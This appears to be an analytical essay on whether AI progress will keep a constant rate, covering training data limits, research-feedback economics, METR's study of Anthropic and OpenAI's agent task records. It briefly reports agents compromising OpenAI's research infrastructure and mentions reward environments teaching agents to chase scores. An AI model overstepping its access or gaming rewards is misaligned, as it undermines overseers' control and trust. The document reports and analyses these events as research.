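Pretraining also needs text, and people write a limited amount of it. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published a forecast of when developers would use up the supply, which they revised in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates that there are 300 trillion tokens of high-quality training data and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032.

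That window has now opened, and a rough calculation shows why it is so wide. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. At the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind's Chinchilla work recommended, a run of 10^26 operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock. But Patel and Han report that developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than Chinchilla recommended, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the same run processes about 180 trillion tokens, or 60% of the stock. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a developer would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years in the first case and seven months in the second. Developers can repeat text, though training for dozens of passes on a small, carefully filtered collection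 gives worse results than training on a larger, rougher one.

The forecast limit has not yet caused a visible stall. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, so they needed less text than the trend in compute would suggest. Developers had also begun to generate their own data.

Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes SemiAnalysis analysts as saying that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but did not release it. They say Anthropic instead used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's outputs. This is good evidence that a large model can pass on ability to a smaller one, but weaker evidence that synthetic data can improve the largest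 models, which have no stronger model to learn from.

RL provides another kind of training data. A developer builds an environment, meaning a task with an automatic check, and the model produces new data each time it attempts the task. The supply depends on how many good tasks a company can build and on the compute for the attempts, not on how much people have written. This supply is easiest to extend in programming and mathematics, where tasks are verifiable. Quality is also a limit. IT之家 reports that Kaplan warned that flawed reward environments can teach agents to chase scores.

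### How much better data has contributed

The stock of text matters more if data has driven much of past progress, as it did in Patel and Han's small-model experiment. There, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of gain hardly depended on each other, and simply adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

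The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold a year that Epoch AI estimated for algorithms in general. Part of the gap could come from secret methods, since the experiment used only published recipes, and part from later training, which it left out.

The experiment's small scale also limits what it can show, because its largest models took only 10^19 operations to train, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 run. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models more, because large ones have spare capacity for poor text. They also think their figure undervalues model design, which mainly helped by making very large runs possible. Without the changes that keep training stable across many thousands of chips, developers could not have used most of the compute they bought.

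Patel and Han's result still matters for the constant-rate view. A company can filter a fixed collection of data better each year, but only until it has found the best selection. If synthetic data fails to enlarge the collection, the main source of pretraining gains in their experiment would run out. They did not test synthetic data and say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

### What would settle it

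A real slowdown in compute growth would be the cleanest test. If the growth rate of the leading developers' research compute fell by half, a 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to 7.2 months under the formula from Whitfill and colleagues. The horizon would then grow about 3-fold in a year instead of 10-fold. METR could probably detect that difference by measuring a few models on the same tasks. An unchanged doubling time would mean that better methods had replaced the missing compute.

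Forecasters could get better evidence before 2028. If developers published their yearly research compute and the operations each model used for pretraining and RL, outsiders could see whether RL had reached its ceiling and whether progress slowed when it did. To test the limits of data, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with synthetic text and one without, at a scale well above 10^19 operations, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the benefit of synthetic text held up or grew with size, that would suggest that the stock of human text no longer sets the limit.

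## Whether AI's part in AI research changes the growth rate

Forecasts of a slowdown in compute mostly assume that people will keep doing the research. If AI systems take over more of it, better algorithms could make up for the missing chips, and progress could speed up even without more chips. Economists' standard equation relating research effort to progress shows under what conditions this feedback would keep the growth rate constant.

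### The research equation

Let A be the level of a technology. In AI, A can stand for the efficiency of algorithms, so that A doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same result. Let L be research effort. The equation is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces only 71% as much growth once A has doubled.

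Suppose first that L grows at a fixed rate n, as it would if companies hired steadily. Extra effort pushes the growth rate up by λn a year, while harder ideas pull it down by β times the growth rate itself. If A is growing quickly, the pull is stronger and growth slows. If A is growing slowly, the push is stronger and growth picks up. Either way it settles where the two balance:

growth rate of A = λn / β

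If λ/β is 1.5 and research effort doubles every year, A doubles every eight months. A therefore normally grows at a constant exponential rate as long as research effort does.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with kA, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

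Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | Growth | Fifth doubling takes | All five doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Accelerates | 5 months | 41 months |
| 1 | 1 | Stays exponential | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1 | 1.3 | Slows | 28 months | 95 months |

Once AI does the research, the growth rate stays constant only if λ equals β, and there is no known reason why they should be equal. If λ exceeds β, the doubling times shrink towards zero and the curve becomes infinite at a finite date, unless something else runs out first. If λ is smaller than β, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

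Today's research lies between these extremes, because people still direct it and AI makes them faster. If AI raised their speed once and then stopped improving as an assistant, the gain in the growth rate would fade, so a lasting speed-up needs assistance that keeps improving. For example, suppose A was growing threefold a year, β is 0.5, and AI help suddenly doubles the growth rate. If effort then grows only at its old rate, after one year progress will be 1.4 times as fast as before AI, and after two years 1.2 times.

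### Estimates of the ratio

Because the outcome depends on whether λ/β is above 1, forecasters try to estimate the ratio from past data. When effort grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by that of effort. In their forecast of a compute slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used a value of 0.95, just under the threshold. They took it from earlier work on OpenAI, with experiment compute as the only input. Tom Davidson's toy model, one of the methods behind the AI Futures Project's November dates, assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which requires a ratio above 1.

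These estimates are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows the inputs well, and a rough calculation shows how much the inputs matter. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year, while Patel and Han's small-model experiment gave 1.9-fold. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows between 1.5-fold and twofold a year, and the table uses the upper figure.

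| What counts as research effort | λ/β if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | λ/β if they improve 1.9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Researchers and compute equally | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Researchers only | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The results fall on both sides of 1, so the historical record doesn't settle whether full automation would speed growth up or let it slow down. The ratio could also change once AI does the work, because thousands of copies of one model might duplicate each other's ideas more than thousands of different people would, which would lower λ.

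### Why experiments need compute as well as labour

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. The usual way to include this is to let labour and experiments multiply each other, a form that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

growth rate of A = c × (L^a × E^(1−a))^λ × A^(−β)

Here E is the compute available for experiments and a is the weight on labour. If a is 0.5 and λ is 1, making researchers four times as fast doubles the growth rate, and making them a hundred times as fast raises it tenfold.

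This raises the threshold for runaway growth. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A but the number of experiments doesn't, growth accelerates only when aλ exceeds β. With equal weights, λ/β must be above 2, and every entry in the table is below 2.

Full automation could still raise the growth rate without making it rise forever. For example, suppose that labour and compute have equal weights and λ equals β. If the human workforce doubles once a year and experimental compute doubles twice, algorithms double 1.5 times a year before automation and settle at two doublings a year afterwards.

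But the threshold for λ/β may not be that high, because better algorithms can also reduce the compute an experiment needs. A test that once took 1,000 chips might take 500. If that holds for most useful experiments, E also grows with A and the threshold goes back to 1. If the useful experiments are nearly as big as the latest training run, the compute they need doesn't fall, and compute still slows progress. Labour and experiments might also substitute for each other less easily than the formula assumes. In the extreme case, where each idea needs a fixed amount of testing, faster researchers would have to wait for chips.

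### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on what AI now adds to research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, ending on 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

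The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely, based on the equation. Because returns diminish and so much of past progress came from compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

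METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic used more compute every year, but the growth rate had not risen enough to explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though it thought other causes had played a large part when it began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains the reasoning that Anthropic let METR share. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but they don't easily explain why it lasted. The speed-up also began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

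AI helped mostly as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked. METR found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life". Anthropic estimated that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

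METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and saw none that would stop further progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The finding matters because a bottleneck in experiments is the main reason to expect the feedback to stay weak.

The study is also relevant to a promise Anthropic has made. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could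 plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a share-offering document that it has crossed the threshold.

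### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute, which Cotra thinks means improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must then speed up by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up and in AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that research labour must speed up 4 to 9 times.

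That would be enough to start the acceleration but not to sustain it, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that after several months at the higher pace, the necessary labour speed-up is about tenfold, meaning each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and typing in one. Having ten times as many staff would help far less.

The required speed-up depends heavily on the overall figure. The table repeats the first steps of the calculation using Epoch AI's growth rates, which are fivefold a year for training compute and threefold a year for algorithms. It assumes that the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, that AI caused the whole acceleration and that ideas have not yet become harder to find.

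| Overall speed-up | How much faster algorithms must improve | How much faster researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.7× | 3× |
| 1.4× | 2.0× | 4× |
| 2× | 3.5× | 12× |
| 3× | 5.9× | 35× |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 thus corresponds to a threefold to 35-fold gain in the speed of research labour. A threefold gain would make AI a very good assistant, but a 35-fold gain would mean it had replaced most of what researchers used to do, which is hard to reconcile with interviews in which staff still described AI as an assistant. The top of the range would therefore need something besides faster labour, such as better use of experiments or a cause unrelated to AI.

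### Objections to the doubling

Part of the rise may be the one-off jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord argues progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before once this jump is allowed for. According to the table, that would cut the required gain in labour from 12-fold to fourfold.

METR's answer relies on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Their scores rule out a jump followed by growth at the old rate, but not a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, which is what Ord and dprkay propose. dprkay also notices that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and infers that they are versions of the same base models.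 In that case, they add less independent evidence to the chart than unrelated models would. dprkay guesses that the pace has doubled only recently and was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is probably true, since METR stated that the unpublished evidence made it take the finding more seriously. But outsiders can't see that evidence, and the public evidence still supports a figure somewhere between 1.4 and 2.

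The baseline is also open to question. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, so that part of the later rise was the scores catching up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's tests are also close to saturation, which makes further gains harder to measure. According to Rodriguez, the economist Tadepalli checked the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but it convinced him.

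Employees' own productivity estimates can't fill the gap. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. That happens to match the 12-fold figure in the table, but Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

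METR has reason to distrust such answers. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and question framing. In April, Redwood Research called a true fourfold gain in labour very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, now admits he was seriously wrong.

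To avoid relying on self-reports, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated AI's effect on research output from the amount of code written. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. On standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. For example, if output were the product of code and all other inputs, weighted equally, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output. This assumes that each line is as useful as before. If AI wrote twice as many lines to do the same job, the gain would be only twofold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

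The redactions are the hardest problem to overcome. Anthropic had the right to black out any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including algorithmic progress estimates and details of the bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even the people who saw all the evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report named hiring as the biggest or one of the two biggest causes of the speed-up, and that one researcher's favoured explanation was a non-AI factor that Anthropic had blacked out.

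Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision not to publish the causes of the speed-up in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the decision made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, and if AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, that is also the most useful thing a competitor could learn. But while the causes remain unpublished, METR's 80% is an informed guess that nobody else can test.

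### OpenAI's account

OpenAI attributes less of the acceleration in AI progress to AI itself, and says the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 was due "only in a smaller part to automation".

This doesn't directly contradict METR, because the loss doesn't measure the effects of later training. AI may have helped more there, since building tasks and checks involves a lot of programming. Even so, OpenAI's statement is a reason not to assume that any acceleration since AI became useful must come from AI.

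Pachocki expects automation to matter more from now on. He thinks a sudden run of pretraining advances, like the one OpenAI's models produced in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027, because deep learning researchers have missed simple ideas for years. In the research equation, that would be a sudden rise in L. Growth would surge, and β would determine how soon the surge faded. But a model doing mathematics needs no experiments, and Pachocki acknowledges that pretraining research depends on them more.

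### What would settle it

If AI gave researchers a one-off boost, progress should slow towards its old rate as ideas get harder to find, as in the example where a doubled pace fell to 1.4 times the old rate after a year. If the feedback is strong, the pace should stay doubled or keep rising. AECI scores could distinguish these outcomes by late 2027 even if Anthropic publishes nothing else, provided that it adds harder tests as the present ones saturate and doesn't change its compute growth much in the meantime.

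To estimate λ and β separately, researchers would need yearly figures for algorithmic efficiency, staff, AI use and experimental compute at one company. While all of these grew steadily together, researchers could estimate only the ratio of the two parameters. Useful AI assistants arrived suddenly and broke that pattern, so the figures from 2025 onwards are unusually informative. METR saw many of them. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks. That analysis would help most if it included these yearly figures, even as an index that hides the absolute levels.

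A controlled trial would be the best test of how much AI contributes. According to Bowley, METR's attempt to repeat its 2025 trial failed partly because many developers now refuse to work without AI. A company could avoid this by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen research teams a month or two before the others, who would keep using the previous model. It would then compare how much compute each team's discoveries saved instead of asking people how productive they felt. Teams share ideas, so the trial would somewhat understate the difference, and it would measure only the gain from one model to the next. A series of such trials would show whether that gain was growing, as the accelerating case requires.

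## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks, as do most of the steep growth rates in AI. The time horizon and the capability indices rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of check, so models get the most practice on the kinds of task in the tests. A single steady rate best fitted Epoch AI's WeirdML series, which is some evidence that the recent speed-up did not reach every test.

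Much real work is harder to check than a test answer. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. If AI improves more slowly at such work, a growth factor taken from tests will overstate how fast AI is becoming useful.

### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

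The best public evidence comes from OpenAI, which tracks how often coding agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report on these figures, an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published on 18 November, reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with others from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete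 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

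The lowest figure is for writing code, the skill models have practiced most. The gap between tests and real work therefore also exists within programming. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to fit a large existing system, and its faults may show up only under heavy use, so it is much harder to check than a programming exercise.

Such large differences also make the overall rate sensitive to what researchers delegate. If they split their requests evenly between monitoring and serving code, the success rates in the table average 52%. If they move to 70% monitoring and 30% serving code, the average rises to 63% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of the rise since March (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, 2026). The overall rate could also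 understate improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

### From a success rate to a horizon

The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more, to 92%, because it can't exceed 100%. To compare these figures with METR's, an analyst has to convert them into a task length, which has no upper limit.

METR's formula sets the odds of success on a task of length t at (H/t)^k, where H is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. Success rates at two lengths are enough to find both. The midpoints of OpenAI's two groups of tasks, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the odds were 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 for the longer ones, so doubling the length divided the odds by about 1.6. That gives a k of 0.66 and an H of 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives a k of 1 and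 an H of 51 minutes. The formula then gives other success rates.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 5.3× | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× | 19 months |

This is a rough calculation from four rounded numbers. Only the 20% figure for March and the 50% figure for October fall within the two-to-eight-hour range of the data, and the 80% row is extrapolated far outside it. But agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 35% of tasks twice as long in October, so even without the formula we can conclude that the length at which they succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

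The horizon at 50% success grew 2.6-fold between March and October, which is not far from METR's rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months it would have grown almost fourfold, but a shift in the mix of tasks could easily produce that difference. The 80% row is quite different. On METR's tests the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, but in OpenAI's record success seems to have spread to longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

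### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the author Ramez Naam estimates from the same record that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. He gets about nine minutes for Google DeepMind from a similar chart that the company published for a single period. Time horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google DeepMind (roughly six hours). Naam finds the original *AI 2027* scenario too high by a factor of more than 100. He also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either kind of forecast implies.

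The two sides of this comparison may measure time differently. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers to a project take, and Naam acknowledges that experts can be up to ten times as fast, as METR's own engineers were on its code. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, a 16-minute task might take METR's testers more than two and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. If the estimates already refer to outsiders, the gap remains 33-fold.

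Success also means something different in the two settings. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but a researcher in a hurry may ask for something vague or impossible. Such failures hardly depend on how long a task is, and they lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon. If 15% of requests are bound to fail and k is 1, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall, which cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter. Its 50% horizon falls by only about 30%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and reports that the uncertainty changes none of the main conclusions. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how common such requests are, or whether they became more common as researchers delegated more.

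The dates are another problem for the claim about growth. June to October is four months, or about one doubling at METR's rate. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training containers and later restored it with heavy restrictions. From 7 August, researchers could run its Astra model only in higher-security environments. Agents may have failed more often under the new rules, or researchers may have given them different work, regardless of any change in the models' ability.

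Naam's point about the level is therefore the stronger one. Even the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of the working week that the best models reached on METR's tests, and only a large error in the time estimates could close that gap. A forecaster who treats the test horizon as the length of job a company can delegate without checking the work will be badly wrong. OpenAI's figures do show slow growth at 80% success, but that result depends on one company, a few months of data and a measure that a modest number of badly posed requests can distort.

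An 80% horizon of 16 minutes also understates how useful the agents are to people who can check and correct them. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A researcher can start several agents and discard the bad results, so an agent that fails half the time may still save days. In the six months to July, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Horizons on real work are therefore longer with human help than without it, and the two could grow at different rates.

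### How realistic the test tasks are

The gap is unsurprising given how METR's tasks differ from real work. Witkin notes that the original tasks all had automatic scoring, involved no cooperation or competition with other agents, and rarely punished a single mistake. METR listed these differences itself. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks that take a person at least a minute on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin argues should have been the headline result.

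Those were the models of early 2025, and a low success rate on messy tasks at one date doesn't show how fast ability is growing. Witkin's objection about leaked answers bears more directly on growth. Of the 170 original tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from HCAST and found public solutions for 11 of them. For another ten, the tasks were public but the solutions were not. A model that saw an answer in training may only be remembering it. If newer models had seen more of the answers than older ones, their horizons would have risen faster than their ability, and none of that extra rise would carry over to a company's private code.

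Witkin's argument about pay is less convincing. METR paid its testers by the hour, which rewards slowness, but it also paid bonuses for success and for the fastest time. For example, a tester earning $60 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average would earn another $60 by working an hour longer, but would risk losing the $240 bonus for finishing first. If slow work did inflate the human times, it would raise every model's time horizon, but it would change the growth rate only if people slowed down proportionally more on long tasks.

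### Tasks that need judgement

METR has since begun to test models on work that no program can score. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded them. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of these evaluations useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

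The models are nonetheless improving at this work. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas it rated the best models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That bar is evidently lower than being useful to METR's staff. The ratings are ordinal, so they show progress but not its rate. If "useful" is the next level up, models might reach it within months or need several more years. Matt Putz, who works on the tasks at METR, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends in work that is hard to verify.

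Researchers at OpenAI said that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people must check closely before using it at scale. They credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, pretraining staff described developing some ideas jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff who work on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) similarly reports that Epoch AI's early results from a test called InnovationEval point to "no".

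*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) goes further and describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning could plausibly cause this, because a choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong, so a developer can't have a model practise it thousands of times a day. But the evidence that the chasm is growing is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. If models go from clearly below METR's bar on evaluation design to just above it in a year, while their time horizon on tests grows tenfold, their judgement could be either falling behind or keeping pace.

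### A constant gap or a widening one

Defenders of the constant rate can accept nearly all of this, because performance can be lower on real work than on tests and still grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would bring agents that can do days or weeks of software work within a decade. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Even Naam's 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 18 months. If real work follows the same curve 18 months late, the growth multiplier stays the same and only the dates change. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also found exponential trends in other domains, which supports this argument, though those trends also come from tests.

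If the rates differ, the delay keeps growing. If the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon every five months, the ratio between them doubles about every 13 months, so today's 18-fold gap at 50% success would be 36-fold by the end of 2027. Real-work horizons would still grow exponentially, but forecasts based on tests would be further off each year. Over a few months, equal and unequal rates look almost the same.

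OpenAI could separate them sooner by holding the tasks fixed. It could save several hundred tasks that researchers delegated in one month, along with the code as it stood at the time, and run every later model on them without human help. Changes in what people delegate would then not affect the results. The company would have to keep the finished work out of its training data, or later models might reproduce it from training. Running the same models on METR's tests would give a second growth rate for the same period.

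Researchers could also grade each result twice, with an automatic check and by asking whether an expert would use the work unchanged. Suppose experts accept 60% of the solutions that pass the check. If that share stays the same at every task length as models improve, the time horizons measured by the two grades grow at the same rate. If it falls, real usefulness is growing more slowly than the test scores. For open-ended work such as evaluation design, METR could mix AI-made and human-made designs and have its staff judge them without knowing which is which. It could then track the odds that staff prefer the AI's design from one model to the next, instead of judging whether each model meets a threshold.

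## Whether risk grows at the same rate as capability

In OpenAI's record of delegated tasks, agents began to succeed occasionally at much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Low reliability is much less of a problem for an attacker, who can try again after a failure, than for a company that wants dependable work. If an agent breaks into a network in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. The danger from AI can therefore grow faster than its usefulness, though it can also grow more slowly, because harm depends on much more than a model's capabilities.

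### The components of risk

People who ask whether AI is getting riskier may be asking about any of four things. Dangerous capability is the harm a model could do if it or its user tried. The rate of unwanted behaviour is how often a model does something its developer and user don't want. Exposure is how widely people use a model and how much access they give it, for example to files, bank accounts or the internet. Safeguards are measures that prevent or stop harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its actions and restricting who may use it.

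For harm that a model causes by misbehaving, a simple formula combines them:

expected harm per year = N × q × (1 − s) × D

N, the exposure, is the number of tasks people give the model in a year. The share of those tasks in which the model does something harmful is q, and the share of harmful actions that safeguards stop is s. D is the average damage from an action that gets through, and it depends on the model's dangerous capability. If a model does 100 million tasks a year and acts harmfully in one of every 100,000, and safeguards stop 90% of those actions, 100 get through. At $10,000 each, the expected harm is $1 million a year. For deliberate misuse, q would be the share of tasks in which a user tries to do harm.

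Because risk is the product of its components, its growth factor is the product of theirs. In the hypothetical example below, exposure triples and damage quadruples with each generation, while the other two components change irregularly.

| Generation | Tasks (N) | Harmful share (q) | Share not stopped (1 − s) | Damage (D) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3× | 0.5× | 0.5× | 4× | 3× |
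| Third | 3× | 2× | 1× | 4× | 24× |
| Fourth | 3× | 0.1× | 1× | 4× | 1.2× |

Harm grows at a constant rate only if all four components do, or if their irregularities cancel out. The formula also treats the components as independent. If models misbehave most on long, difficult tasks where mistakes do more damage, the true harm is higher than the product of the four components.

### Dangerous capability in cybersecurity

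The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the leading companies' models, has the best series on a dangerous capability. It adapts METR's time horizon to cybersecurity. Each task requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small simulated system, and AISI measures its length by the time an expert needs. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

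Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately applied METR's method with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's results. The table also includes AISI's calculation of the growth in METR's software horizon.

| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
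| AISI, cyber (November 2025 estimate) | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, cyber (February 2026 estimate) | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
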